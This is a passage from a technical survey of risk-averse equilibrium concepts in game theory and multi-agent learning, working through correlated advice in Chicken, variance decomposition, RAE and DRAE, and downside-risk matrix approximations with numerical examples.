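Brautbar and colleagues use correlated equilibria, in which a third party draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everyone knows and privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player ever wants to disobey. Each player already has a definite action when it considers the risk, so it faces no risk from randomising its own choice.

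Such an equilibrium always exists if the players' objectives are continuous and convex in their own probabilities, as with a variance penalty. The proof, which is essentially Crawford's, finds an equilibrium in beliefs and has the third party draw each player's action independently with the probabilities in those beliefs. Under other attitudes to risk, such an equilibrium may not exist. Fiat and Papadimitriou note that Crawford's game with unequal prizes has no correlated equilibrium if the players value a gamble at the midpoint between its best and worst possible outcomes.

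The third party can also coordinate the players' actions, as Brautbar and colleagues show with the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve (chicken) or keep going (dare).

| | Other chickens | Other dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Chicken** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Let q be the probability that the other driver dares. Chickening has a mean payoff of 6 − 4q and daring a mean payoff of 7 − 7q, so risk-neutral drivers dare with probability 1/3 in the mixed equilibrium. The variances are 16q(1 − q) for chickening and 49q(1 − q) for daring. The two variances differ at q = 1/3, so drivers with a variance penalty have no mixed equilibrium of the ordinary kind.

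With independent advice, each driver must be willing to follow either instruction, so both actions must be worth the same:

6 − 4q − 16γq(1 − q) = 7 − 7q − 49γq(1 − q).

This simplifies to 3q − 1 + 33γq(1 − q) = 0. When γ is 4/99, the solution is q = 1/4. Daring then has the higher mean, 5.25 against 5, but its variance is about 9.2 against 3, and both actions are worth about 4.88 after the variance penalty. The chance of a collision falls from one in nine to one in sixteen.

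Correlated advice can prevent the collision altogether. The third party tells both drivers to chicken three times in five, and otherwise tells one to dare and the other to chicken. A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other will chicken, so she obeys and gets 7 instead of 6. A driver who hears "chicken" thinks that the other will dare with probability 1/4. At that probability, chickening and daring are worth the same to her, so she has no reason to disobey.

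Correlation also helps risk-neutral drivers. They obey an instruction to chicken only if the probability that the other driver will dare is at least 1/3, so to rule out collisions, the third party can tell both to chicken at most half the time. The table separates the effect of coordination from the effect of caution.

| | Both chicken | One dares | Both dare | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
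| Mixed Nash equilibrium, γ = 0 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 4.67 |
| Best collision-free advice, γ = 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 5.25 |
| Independent advice, γ = 4/99 | 9/16 | 3/8 | 1/16 | 5.06 |
| Best collision-free advice, γ = 4/99 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 0 | 5.40 |

Most of the gain comes from coordination, but caution adds to it. Each driver does better when the other is less willing to dare, so both earn more on average even though neither is trying to maximise the average.

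Even with the third party, a driver does not know in advance which instruction they will receive. A driver told "dare" gets 7, and one told "chicken" gets 5 on average, so a driver who assessed the arrangement before the draw would still face this variance. The solution works because the drivers consider risk only after they hear their instructions.

### When players bear the risk of their own mixing

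The same question of timing arises when a player tosses its own coin. If it sees the result before acting, the only remaining risk comes from the other players, and it can ignore the coin if it prefers the other action. When it acts, its own randomness is still a risk only if it has given up the final decision. Phade and Anantharam (2020), in *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players*, call this a black-box strategy. The player gives the probabilities to a trusted person or device, which draws an action and carries it out without consulting the player again.

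"Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players" studies players who follow cumulative prospect theory, a model of human choice in which people give too much weight to small chances of extreme outcomes. In one example, Alice prefers a 34 per cent chance of $20,000 to a 17 per cent chance of $30,000. She would like even more to take the first gamble with probability 16/17 and the second with probability 1/17, because this mixture includes a 1 per cent chance of $30,000, which she overweights. But if she makes the random choice herself and it picks the second gamble, she will switch to the first. To get the mixture she wants, she therefore needs a black box that chooses for her and doesn't let her switch.

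Phade and Anantharam find that an equilibrium can fail to exist when players use black boxes and everyone knows the exact probabilities the others have chosen. An equilibrium always exists if players can be uncertain about either which black box another player is using or which action that player will take.

Players with a variance penalty have no use for a black box in equilibrium, because a best response takes the opponent's strategy as given. That assumption leaves out a common reason for randomising, to avoid being predictable. If Column could discover Row's choice in Crawford's game, Row would get nothing from a pure strategy. A black box that plays U two-thirds of the time gives Row a mean payoff of 2/3 whatever Column does, or at least 0.577 after the penalty with γ = 0.1. A cautious player who expects an opponent to discover its choice therefore has good reason to accept the risk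 that its own randomising creates.

People may also have to make other plans before they learn the result of their own coin toss or other randomising device. A driver who promises an arrival time before knowing whether they will overtake must choose a time that fits neither outcome well. Crawford cites work by Kreps and Porteus showing that even someone who maximises expected utility appears to dislike mixing in such situations if the model leaves out the extra decision. The player's own randomness does make them worse off in that case, because they have to plan early.

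Players' expectations can also make them avoid randomizing. Dato, Grunewald and Müller (2015), in *Expectation-Based Loss Aversion and Strategic Interaction*, study players who compare each reward with the rewards they expected, and mind a shortfall more than they enjoy an equal gain. If a player's expectations adjust to its choice, then choosing to toss a coin creates a chance of disappointment. Such players refuse to mix unless the actions have identical consequences, so some games have no equilibrium. Interpreting mixtures as beliefs restores one. If a player's expectations are instead fixed before it acts, it can plan to mix and be willing to carry out the plan. Dato and colleagues prove that an equilibrium then always exists in games with two players and two actions each.

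A rational player arguably should not have a taste for mixing. Crawford describes a result by Green that someone with such a taste can be led, through a series of gambles that are each acceptable at the time, to a worse distribution of wealth than they started with. It is less clear whether people in fact dislike mixing. An experiment by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak found that some people chose to randomise, but its design could not detect a distaste for it. In three experiments from the late 1980s, by Camerer, by Chew and Waller, and by Conlisk, departures from indifference were split about equally between liking mixing and disliking it.

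## The view that only the randomness of others counts

Most recent work on learning agents applies the risk penalty only to uncertainty from outside the player, because players control their own randomness but not that of others. A driver, for example, chooses how often to overtake but can't control whether the car in the other lane pulls out. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2025), in *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics*, give two reasons for the narrower penalty. Research on single agents in uncertain environments has long made the same choice, often without stating it, and an equilibrium always exists under this penalty, whereas it may not if players are also averse to their own randomness. The second reason explains why the theory works, but not why a player should disregard its own randomness, which depends on what the narrower penalty measures.

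### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance separates the two sources of uncertainty. If there is no environmental risk, a player's reward R satisfies

Var(R) = Var(E[R | others' actions]) + E[Var(R | others' actions)].

To find the first term, we average the reward over the player's own mixing for each combination of actions the others might take, then compute the variance of those averages. The second term is the variance that remains once we know the others' actions, and it comes entirely from the player's own mixing.

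Suppose a driver tosses a fair coin to decide whether to overtake, and the other driver pulls out one time in ten. If the other driver stays in lane, the first driver's reward is 5 or 20, with an average of 12.5. If the other driver pulls out, it is 0 or −50, with an average of −25. These averages are 37.5 apart, so the other driver causes a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 × 37.5², or 126.6. The coin toss adds 113.1, for a total of 239.7. A player in a risk-averse equilibrium (RAE) counts only the 126.6, while a player who dislikes all randomness counts the total.

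This change reverses the effect of mixing. Under the total penalty, mixing two actions with different means adds variance. But the variance caused by others is never larger for a mixture than the weighted average of the two actions' variances. It can be much smaller if the actions do badly against different opposing actions, just as a portfolio of two shares can vary less than either share. The objective is therefore concave in the player's own probabilities, and a player may strictly prefer to mix.

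### How RAE works

Slumbers and colleagues build RAE from the player's payoff table and the opponent's mixed strategy. Let rⱼᵢ be the reward of the player's action j against the opponent's action i, let qᵢ be the probability of action i, and let mⱼ be the average reward of action j. The covariance of actions j and k is

cⱼₖ = Σᵢ qᵢ (rⱼᵢ − mⱼ)(rₖᵢ − mₖ).

When j and k are the same action, this is the variance of that action's reward. Otherwise it measures how much the two actions' rewards rise and fall together as the opponent's action changes. If the other driver overtakes with probability 0.01, the covariances are as follows.

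| | Stay in lane | Overtake |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay in lane** | 0.25 | 3.47 |
| **Overtake** | 3.47 | 48.51 |

If the player uses action j with probability pⱼ, the variance of the mixture is Σⱼ Σₖ pⱼpₖcⱼₖ. This equals the first term in the law of total variance. It is also the standard formula for portfolio variance, with probabilities in place of shares of the investor's money.

The player then maximises its expected reward minus γ times this variance. The probabilities must sum to one, and each must be at least the tremble ε. The objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear, so this is a quadratic programme, which standard software solves quickly when the objective is concave. Two strategies form an RAE if each solves this problem against the other.

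The trembles are essential because the covariances are weighted by the opponent's probabilities, so an action the opponent never uses adds nothing to the variance, however bad it would be. Slumbers and colleagues considered weighting all the opponent's actions equally, but expected players to do better by hedging against the more likely ones.

Reinhard Selten had already used trembles in his trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, but his players still maximise expected reward, which does little to deter overtaking. A 1 per cent chance that the other driver pulls out lowers the average reward for overtaking from 20 to 19.3, still well above the 4.95 for staying. It also raises the variance of overtaking from zero to 48.5, so a variance penalty deters it much more.

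*Risk-Averse Equilibrium for Games* (Yekkehkhany, Murray and Nagi, 2020) uses the same name and abbreviation for a different idea, in which players maximise the probability of getting the largest reward.

### Existence and minimum variance

Slumbers and colleagues prove that an RAE exists in every game with finitely many players and actions. They use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is about rules that assign a set of points to each point. Here, the points are strategy profiles, and the rule assigns to each profile all the best responses to it. A profile that belongs to its own set is an equilibrium. The theorem guarantees such a profile under four conditions:

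- The set of all strategy profiles is closed, bounded and convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Probabilities that sum to one and are at least ε meet this condition, provided that ε is small enough for all the actions to fit.
- Every profile has at least one best response. This holds because a continuous objective on a closed and bounded set reaches a maximum.
- Any mixture of two best responses is also a best response. This follows from the concavity of the objective.
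- If a sequence of strategies converges, and best responses to them converge too, the limit of the responses is a best response to the limit of the strategies. This follows from continuity.

The third condition is the one that fails when a player's own randomness counts as risk.

Slumbers and colleagues also prove that, against a given opponent, RAE gives the least variance for a chosen expected reward. Suppose a player wants an average reward of at least μ with as little variance as possible. Lagrange multipliers turn this into minimising the variance minus t times the mean, for some number t. Dividing by t and reversing the sign gives the RAE objective with γ = 1/t. Each μ therefore corresponds to some γ, although Slumbers and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know in advance which γ will produce a desired average.

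This result has very little content with only two actions, because if their means differ, only one mixture has any given mean. It matters more in the earlier game where one action pays 10 against L and 0 against R, another does the reverse, and a third always pays 4. If the opponent is equally likely to play L or R, the first two actions each have a mean of 5 and a variance of 25. An even mixture of them averages 5 against both L and R, so RAE assigns it zero variance. This mixture is the best response for every positive γ, so the player never takes the certain 4, although a player with square-root utility would prefer it. Yet the mixture pays either 0 or 10 in any single game, like the actions it combines. The minimum-variance result therefore applies only to the variance that the opponent causes.

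The result also concerns best responses. If both players become more cautious, each faces a different opponent strategy, and the proof does not imply that the variance will be lower in the new equilibrium. RAE also leaves out environmental risk, a limitation that Slumbers and colleagues list in their later paper on downside risk.

### The best response in the overtaking game

Suppose the other driver overtakes with probability 0.01, and let p be the probability that our driver overtakes. Our driver averages 5 + 15p if the other stays and −50p if the other pulls out. The gap between these is 5 + 65p, so the objective is

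4.95 + 14.35p − 0.0099γ(5 + 65p)².

Slumbers and colleagues compare overtaking with probability 0.99 and with probability 0.01. The variances are 47.6 and 0.32. Rounding the means to 20 and 5, they conclude that it is optimal to stay in lane once γ exceeds 0.32. (With exact means, the switch is at about 0.30. Their introduction gives the other driver's chance of overtaking as 0.01 per cent, but the figures are for a probability of 0.01.)

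Neither strategy is the best response at that point, however. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

p = (11.15/γ − 5)/65,

as long as the answer lies between 0.01 and 0.99. The driver therefore overtakes as often as possible until γ reaches about 0.16, and then gradually less. At γ = 0.32 the driver still overtakes about 46 per cent of the time. That mixture is worth 7.7 after the penalty, compared with 5.0 for staying and 3.9 for overtaking. Overtaking falls to its minimum only when γ reaches about 1.97.

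| γ | Share of overtaking | Average reward | Variance from the other driver | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 99% | 19.2 | 47.6 | 50.1 |
| 0.20 | 78% | 16.2 | 30.8 | 73.2 |
| 0.32 | 46% | 11.5 | 12.0 | 73.5 |
| 0.50 | 27% | 8.8 | 4.9 | 53.3 |
| 1.00 | 9% | 6.3 | 1.2 | 22.5 |
| 2.00 | 1% | 5.1 | 0.3 | 2.8 |

The last two columns move in opposite directions at first. As γ rises from 0.10 to 0.32, the variance that RAE counts falls by three quarters, but total variance rises by almost half. Most of the extra variance is harmless, because it comes from the driver sometimes getting 5 instead of 20, while the chance of a blocked road falls from about 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Even so, this driver's rewards vary more than a bolder driver's.

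For very cautious drivers (γ above 1.97), staying in lane as much as possible is the best response to every strategy open to the other driver. In equilibrium, both drivers therefore stay in lane, apart from trembles. This is the fair outcome, which is not a Nash equilibrium.

The result depends on ε as much as on γ. If trembles are ten times rarer (ε = 0.001), the drivers reach this outcome only when γ exceeds 22.7. If there are no trembles, they may never reach it, because a predictable opponent carries no risk and both pure equilibria remain equilibria for every γ, as they do under the total penalty. Someone who uses RAE to make drivers careful therefore needs evidence for the assumed rate at which other drivers make mistakes.

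### Averaging before or after measuring risk

In RAE, the player first averages over its own mixing and then applies the risk measure. Mazumdar and colleagues call this order of calculation aggregate risk aversion. The second-order expected utility that Beggs fitted to laboratory data uses the same order. Action-dependent risk aversion applies the risk measure first and then averages over the player's own mixing.

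For the driver who tosses a coin against someone who pulls out one time in ten, staying has a variance of 2.25 and overtaking a variance of 441. The action-dependent variance is the average of these, 221.6, which lies between the aggregate variance of 126.6 and the total of 239.7. Of the total, 126.6 comes from the other driver's choice alone, because our driver does worse on average when the other pulls out. Another 18.1 comes from our driver's choice alone, because overtaking has the higher mean. The remaining 95.1 comes from the interaction between the two choices, because overtaking is much better than staying if the other driver stays and much worse if the other driver pulls out. Action-dependent risk aversion includes this interaction, which aggregate risk aversion leaves out.

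A player with action-dependent risk aversion mixes only when several actions are equally good after the penalty, as in an equilibrium in beliefs. In the overtaking game, when the other driver overtakes with probability 0.01, such a player switches abruptly from overtaking to staying as γ rises past 0.30. The two-strategy comparison by Slumbers and colleagues shows the same switch, although RAE itself uses the aggregate form.

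Mazumdar and colleagues describe aggregate risk aversion as the more conservative of the two forms, but note that, by Jensen's inequality, it never assigns a strategy more risk than the action-dependent form does. In the overtaking game, neither form always leads to more caution. The aggregate player begins to hold back sooner, at 0.16, but doesn't stop overtaking (apart from trembles) until 1.97. Mazumdar and colleagues cite work by Oprea and Robalino as evidence that the aggregate form may describe people better. They focus on the aggregate form mainly because it is easier to analyse, and prove that equilibria exist under both.

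### Planning against an adversary

Both forms are equivalent to planning against an imaginary adversary who can distort the other players' strategies at a cost. Mazumdar and colleagues derive this from the theorem about convex risk measures. Under aggregate risk aversion, a strategy is worth

the minimum, over all distributions d of the others' actions, of (average reward if the others play d) + (cost of changing their real strategies to d).

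A single adversary knows the player's probabilities but not which action the player will draw. Action-dependent risk aversion uses a separate adversary for each action, so the distortion can depend on the draw. Better-informed adversaries do at least as much damage, so the action-dependent risk is never smaller than the single-adversary risk. As a player becomes more risk-averse, the penalty for distortion shrinks, until the player treats everyone else as hostile and maximises its worst-case payoff. Recent learning methods start from this form, including those in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) and *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026).

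The theorem does not cover variance directly, because a player with a variance penalty can prefer a dominated action, which no convex risk measure allows. But Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, study people who fear that their model of the world is wrong, and a version of their adversary fits. This adversary pays according to the squared relative change in each probability. The cheapest way to do damage is then to multiply the probability of each outcome by

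1 − 2γ(outcome − mean),

which makes bad outcomes likelier and good ones rarer. The player's worst case, including the adversary's cost, is exactly the mean minus γ times the variance. This works as long as no outcome exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2γ), since a probability would otherwise become negative. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) uses the same kind of cost to define a corrected criterion that never favours a dominated choice.

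The adversary explains the pattern of best responses in the overtaking game. When γ is between 0.16 and 1.97, the driver mixes freely and the adversary raises the other driver's chance of overtaking from 0.01 to 3/13, the mixed Nash equilibrium probability at which overtaking and staying have the same average reward. A higher γ lowers the penalty for distortion, so the driver overtakes less. This reduces the adversary's gain from distortion and brings the distorted probability back to 3/13.

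Planning against an adversary can also give opponents a common interest. Mazumdar and colleagues show this with a game in which one player, the receiver, wins 1 from the other, the payer, if their actions match. Suppose the payer uses the first action 30 per cent of the time, and the receiver evaluates rewards by aggregate entropic risk with β = −10. If the receiver raises its use of the first action from 10 to 40 per cent, its average winnings fall from 0.66 to 0.54. But its winnings depend less on what the payer does, so their risk-adjusted value rises from 0.22 to 0.49. The payer loses less on average, so both players prefer the change, even though the game is zero-sum in money.

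Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, point out that an adversary penalized by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the penalty behind entropic risk, cannot add probability to an action that the opponent never uses, because the penalty would be infinite. The adversary for variance cannot do so either, because it can only multiply existing probabilities. Pure equilibria therefore remain equilibria when players do not tremble.

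Their alternative is an adversary who moves probability from one action to another within a fixed budget, and moving it between dissimilar actions uses more of that budget. In their main example, a self-driving car can keep its speed, slow down or stop, and a family can wait or cross the road. In one Nash equilibrium the car keeps its speed and the family waits, but if the family crosses anyway, the car gets −50 and the family −100. If each side maximises its worst-case payoff, the car stops and the family waits, so nobody moves. With a suitable budget, there is an equilibrium in which the car slows down and the family waits.

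In the overtaking game, this adversary could turn a driver who is certain to stay into one who sometimes overtakes. Once the budget exceeds 3/13, our driver would refuse to overtake even without trembles, and both would stay. Lanzetti and colleagues also reject the simpler approach of adding a small uniform chance of error, which resembles the trembles in RAE. They think it covers too limited a range of deviations and is poorly motivated.

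### When the measured risk is zero

Matching pennies is the hardest case for the aggregate form. A player who shows heads and tails equally often has an average reward of zero whether the opponent shows heads or tails, so the aggregate risk is zero. Yet the player wins or loses 1 in every round, so the total variance is 1, the highest possible in this game. All of this variance comes from the interaction between the two players' choices. Action-dependent risk aversion counts it, but assigns a variance of 1 to every strategy against an opponent who plays evenly, so it gives the player no reason to prefer one strategy to another.

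The same thing can happen with environmental risk. In *Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures*, Gangwani and Sinha (2026) average over all the players' mixing before they apply a risk measure to the state of the world. In one of their examples, there are two equally likely states, and a player gets 1 for matching the opponent in one state and for not matching in the other. If the penalty is γ times the average shortfall below the mean, either action is worth 1/2 − γ/4 against an opponent who always plays the same action. An even mixture is worth the full 1/2 because its average payoff is 1/2 in each state, even though the player still ends up with either 0 or 1.

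A defender of the aggregate form could reply that agents play many times, so their own randomness averages out. The aggregate form does describe long-run risk correctly when the player draws a new action each round and the uncertainty about the opponent persists. If the opponent also draws a new action each round, the opponent's randomness averages out as well. Over 100 rounds of matching pennies against such an opponent, who plays evenly, the average reward has a variance of 1/100 whatever the player does. If the opponent instead chooses a side once and keeps it, always showing heads gives an average reward with a variance of 1, while tossing a coin each round reduces the variance to 1/100.

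A similar condition applies to populations. A company might have a thousand cars, half of which overtake. If all the oncoming cars run the same software, and the company doesn't know whether the software will make them pull out, the average reward per car will be close to either 12.5 or −25. The aggregate variance is then the right measure of the company's risk. If oncoming drivers decide independently, there is hardly any risk to the company's average reward. In both cases, the passengers in a car that meets another on a blocked road still lose 50, whatever the company's average.

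Slumbers and colleagues use populations of this kind in their larger simulations, where each player draws one trained program from a collection. However, they depart from the definition of RAE when they train a new program, because they penalize all variation in its reward from step to step, including variation from its own random actions.

A better defence is that the aggregate form measures robustness, meaning how much a player's average reward could fall if its forecast of the others is wrong. For an even mixture in matching pennies, this fall is correctly zero, because no change in the opponent's behaviour can affect the average. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) explicitly aim for robustness in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*. They train each agent against an adversary who must stay close to the partner's current strategy, so that the agent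 still works well when a partner departs from its usual behaviour.

This interpretation gives γ a more concrete meaning. Suppose a driver with γ = 0.03 overtakes whenever possible and faces someone who overtakes 1 per cent of the time. The driver is planning as if the other person overtook about 5 per cent of the time. It is easier for a designer to judge whether an error of that size is plausible than to judge a penalty in squared units of reward. But a robust average does not limit the damage in a single encounter. A designer who wants to prevent individual accidents has to include their harm in the payoffs or penalise the bad outcomes directly.

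## The view that only losses should be penalised

Variance counts an unusually quick journey as a risk, just as it counts a journey delayed by a blocked road. The downside risk-aware equilibrium (DRAE) of Slumbers and colleagues penalises only shortfalls, which it measures with the lower partial moment. The idea is almost as old as portfolio theory. Estrada (2007), in *Mean-Semivariance Optimization*, points out that Harry Markowitz, who built that theory on variance, thought semivariance the more plausible measure of risk. Markowitz used variance because it required less computation and was more convenient and more familiar.

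### Variance and dominated actions

Suppose that action A always pays 1, while action B pays 1 or 10, depending on which of two equally likely actions the opponent takes. B has a mean of 5.5 and a variance of 20.25, so it is worth 5.5 − 20.25γ after the variance penalty. When γ exceeds about 0.22, this is less than 1 and the player chooses A, even though B never pays less than A.

A player that follows RAE can also mix, and it moves away from B more gradually as γ rises. Once γ exceeds 0.11, it plays B with probability 1/(9γ), so at γ = 1 it chooses the worse action 89 per cent of the time.

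B does at least as well as A against both of the opponent's actions, so no error in forecasting the opponent could make A the better choice. Penalising variance is sometimes defensible as a guard against such errors, but not here. It also stops being equivalent to assuming an imaginary adversary once γ exceeds 0.11.

B has first-order stochastic dominance over A, meaning that B is no more likely than A to fall short, whatever the target. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (2013) treats this as a standard that nobody could reasonably dispute. Second-order dominance is weaker, requiring only that the average shortfall is no larger, whatever the target. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999) explain in *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models* that all risk-averse players who prefer larger rewards should respect it.

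If rewards are symmetric around their mean, the semivariance is half the variance, so switching from one to the other only rescales γ. Slumbers and colleagues find that RAE and DRAE coincide, for suitable values of γ, in some symmetric games where every payoff is 1 or −1. In *Avoiding the Downside*, Markowitz, Starer and colleagues (2019) still consider variance the best choice for most portfolios, because it usually approximates expected utility well. Penalising variance becomes a problem when rewards are asymmetric, especially when they include prizes that are large compared with 1/γ.

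### Which penalties avoid the problem

If no outcome gets worse, no shortfall below a fixed threshold can grow, so the lower partial moment can't rise. With τ = 5 and d = 2, this moment is 16 for A and 8 for B. The average of the worst outcomes can't fall either, so CVaR never ranks B below A. Entropic risk never does so either, because it averages an increasing function of the reward. At β = −0.1, its value is 1 for A and about 4.5 for B.

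For CVaR and entropic risk, this holds only up to a certain weight. If the penalty is the gap between the mean and CVaR, the objective equals (1 − γ) × mean + γ × CVaR, so the mean has a negative weight when γ is above 1. With γ = 2 and CVaR over the worst half, B is worth 5.5 − 2 × 4.5 = −3.5, and the player chooses A.

Counting only outcomes below the mean doesn't solve the problem by itself. A bigger prize raises the mean, so the ordinary outcome falls further below it. B has a semivariance of 10.125, and a player who penalises semivariance prefers A once γ exceeds 0.44. The semideviation, which is either the average shortfall below the mean or the square root of the semivariance, works better. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove in *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models* (2001) that neither version reverses second-order dominance if γ is at most 1.

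A rare prize shows why the limit is 1. Suppose a player who is certain to receive 1 is also offered a 1 per cent chance of an extra 9, and can't lose anything by accepting. The chance raises the mean by 0.09 and the average shortfall below the mean from zero to 0.0891, so the player refuses it only if γ exceeds 1.01. If the penalty is the standard deviation instead, the player refuses once γ is just over 0.1, and this threshold falls towards zero as the prize becomes rarer. *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (2023) confirms that neither the variance nor the standard deviation gives a monotonic measure when combined with the mean.

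| Penalty | Outcomes that count | Weights at which a player never prefers a dominated action |
|---|---|---|
| Variance or standard deviation | All departures from the mean | None above zero |
| Semivariance | Those below the mean | None above zero |
| Semideviation | Those below the mean | γ up to 1 |
| Lower partial moment, fixed τ | Those below τ | Every γ |
| Gap between mean and CVaR | The worst fraction | γ up to 1 |
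| Gap between mean and entropic risk | All, with bad ones magnified | γ up to 1 |

Another fix still penalises variance but caps the good outcomes. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* starts from the monotone mean-variance criterion, in which a player treats any reward above a certain level as if it equalled that level. At γ = 0.5 the player counts B's prize of 10 as 3, which makes B worth 1.5. The player no longer prefers A, but also wouldn't care if the prize rose to 100. The stricter criterion that the paper proposes removes this indifference.

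### How DRAE works

Let k stand for a combination of the opponent's action and the state of the world, and wₖ for its probability. Including the state brings in environmental risk. To measure the risk of a mixture, Slumbers and colleagues need a counterpart to covariance. If rᵢₖ is the reward of action i in case k, the co-lower partial moment of actions i and j is

cᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖ max(0, τ − rᵢₖ)^(d−1) (τ − rⱼₖ).

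Only cases in which action i falls short of τ contribute to cᵢⱼ. In those cases, the term is positive if action j also falls short and negative if j does better than τ. When i and j are the same action, the formula gives that action's lower partial moment. If the player uses action i with probability pᵢ, the risk of its strategy is Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢpⱼcᵢⱼ, which has the same form as the formula for portfolio variance.

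This matrix is usually asymmetric, because cᵢⱼ depends on when i falls short and cⱼᵢ on when j does. Quadratic programming needs a symmetric matrix, so Slumbers and colleagues consider three ways to make one:

- The transpose method, from Cumova and Nawrocki (2011), in *A symmetric LPM model for heuristic mean-semivariance analysis*, replaces cᵢⱼ and cⱼᵢ with their average. This leaves the calculated risk of every mixture unchanged.
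- The dual method, from Estrada, counts only cases in which both actions fall short. For d = 2 it multiplies the two shortfalls. It ignores cases in which one action's gain would offset the other's loss.
- The rho method takes the d-th root of each action's lower partial moment, and multiplies the two roots by the correlation between the actions' rewards. That correlation also reflects rewards above τ, so upside variation gets back in. It is undefined for an action that always pays the same.

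The matrix must also be positive definite, meaning that the quadratic expression is positive unless every weight is zero. The player's objective is then strictly concave and has a single maximum. If the matrix is not positive definite, Slumbers and colleagues replace it with the nearest matrix that is, measuring distance by the sum of squared differences between entries. They say the replacement makes little difference in practice.

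In a DRAE, each player faces the same problem as in an RAE, including the trembles, but with this risk in place of the variance. Slumbers and colleagues use Kakutani's theorem to prove that a DRAE exists, as for the RAE. The theorem requires any mixture of two best responses to be a best response too, which holds because the positive definite matrix makes the objective concave. Their proof appeals to the convexity of the set of allowed strategies, but that alone doesn't establish this condition. They also adapt the earlier minimum-variance argument to show that each best response has the least downside risk for its expected reward.

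### Testing the matrix

Both proofs are about the number computed from the matrix, which may not be the player's downside risk. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to play L or R, with τ = 0 and d = 2.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **First action** | −1 | 3 |
| **Second action** | 0 | −2 |

The first action has a lower partial moment of 0.5 × 1² = 0.5, and the second has one of 0.5 × 2² = 2. The first falls short only against L, where the second pays exactly τ, so c₁₂ is zero. The second falls short by 2 against R, where the first exceeds τ by 3, so c₂₁ = 0.5 × 2 × (−3) = −3. (All these figures leave out a common scaling factor.) An even mix therefore has a calculated risk of

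0.25 × (0.5 + 0 − 3 + 2) = −0.125.

A lower partial moment can't be negative. The even mix averages −0.5 against L and 0.5 against R, so its true lower partial moment is 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125. The formula is wrong because it counts all of the first action's gain against R as reducing the mixture's risk. Any gain beyond what offsets the loss is upside and shouldn't reduce the risk.

The next table shows how each method rates the even mix, which mixture it rates safest, and how safe that mixture really is.

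| Method | Risk of the even mix | Share of the first action in the "safest" mix | True lower partial moment of that mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| True lower partial moment | 0.125 | 38% | 0.077 |
| Original matrix, or transpose | −0.125 | 64% | 0.202 |
| Transpose, after the replacement | 0.077 | 62% | 0.191 |
| Rho | 0.125 | 67% | 0.222 |
| Dual | 0.625 | 80% | 0.320 |

All the approximations select mixtures with more than twice the lowest possible risk. Replacing the matrix removes the negative value but hardly improves the selected mixture. The rho method gives the correct risk for the even mix only by coincidence, since it assigns zero risk to a different mixture whose true risk is 0.222.

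No fixed matrix can avoid such errors in general, because which cases count as losses depends on the mixture. Estrada illustrates this with American and Japanese share indices. In 1997 the American index gained 31.0 per cent and the Japanese index lost 21.2 per cent. A portfolio with 80 per cent in American shares made money that year, while one with 10 per cent lost money, so the year counts towards downside risk only for the second portfolio.

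The matrix is exact for d = 2 when all actions fall short in the same cases. In the overtaking game with τ = 0 or τ = 5, for example, the driver falls short only when the other driver pulls out. Errors arise when the actions fall short in different cases, which is also when a player can reduce its risk by mixing.

### Existence without the matrix

DRAE doesn't need the matrix. For each case k, let mₖ be the player's reward averaged over its own mixing, and define the risk directly as

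Σₖ wₖ max(0, τ − mₖ)^d.

Each mₖ is linear in the player's probabilities, so the shortfall max(0, τ − mₖ) is the larger of two linear functions and is therefore convex. Raising a non-negative convex function to a power of at least 1 keeps it convex, and so does taking a weighted average. The objective subtracts this penalty from the expected reward, which is linear, so it is concave whenever d is at least 1. It is also continuous in both players' probabilities, so Kakutani's theorem guarantees an equilibrium without a symmetric matrix or a replacement.

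*Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* (2026) relies on the same kind of condition in games with infinitely many strategies, where a standard existence theorem requires each player's risk to be convex, or at least quasi-convex, in that player's own strategy.

The true best response is also easy to compute. Each case gets an extra variable sₖ that must be at least zero and at least τ − mₖ, and the player maximises the expected reward minus γ Σₖ wₖsₖ^d. As *Downside risk portfolios* explains for investments, this is a linear programme when d = 1 and a quadratic programme when d = 2. If the opponent has 100 actions and there are five states, the programme needs 500 extra variables, which is few for modern software. Markowitz published an exact method for semivariance in 1959, so he and his colleagues object to the common belief that such problems require approximations.

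If d is below 1, the objective is not concave and this proof fails. Under action-dependent risk aversion, an equilibrium still exists for every d, because a penalty with a fixed threshold only changes the payoffs in the table.

### The three test games

Slumbers and colleagues compared DRAE with RAE and Nash equilibrium in three two-player games. They recorded the expected reward and the lower partial moment in equilibrium for a range of values of γ. They then calculated the area under the curve of downside risk against expected reward, over the expected rewards that both DRAE and RAE reached, and scaled the areas so that RAE's was 1.

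| Game | DRAE's downside risk (RAE = 1) |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.20 |
| Asset market | 0.23 |
| Product portfolio | 0.93 |

The synthetic game has 100 actions with randomly drawn rewards. Twenty actions have high variance, twenty have strongly skewed rewards, and the rest have low variance and less skew. The Nash equilibrium earned a high reward, but its variance and lower partial moment were also high. As γ rose, RAE lowered the variance but raised the lower partial moment.

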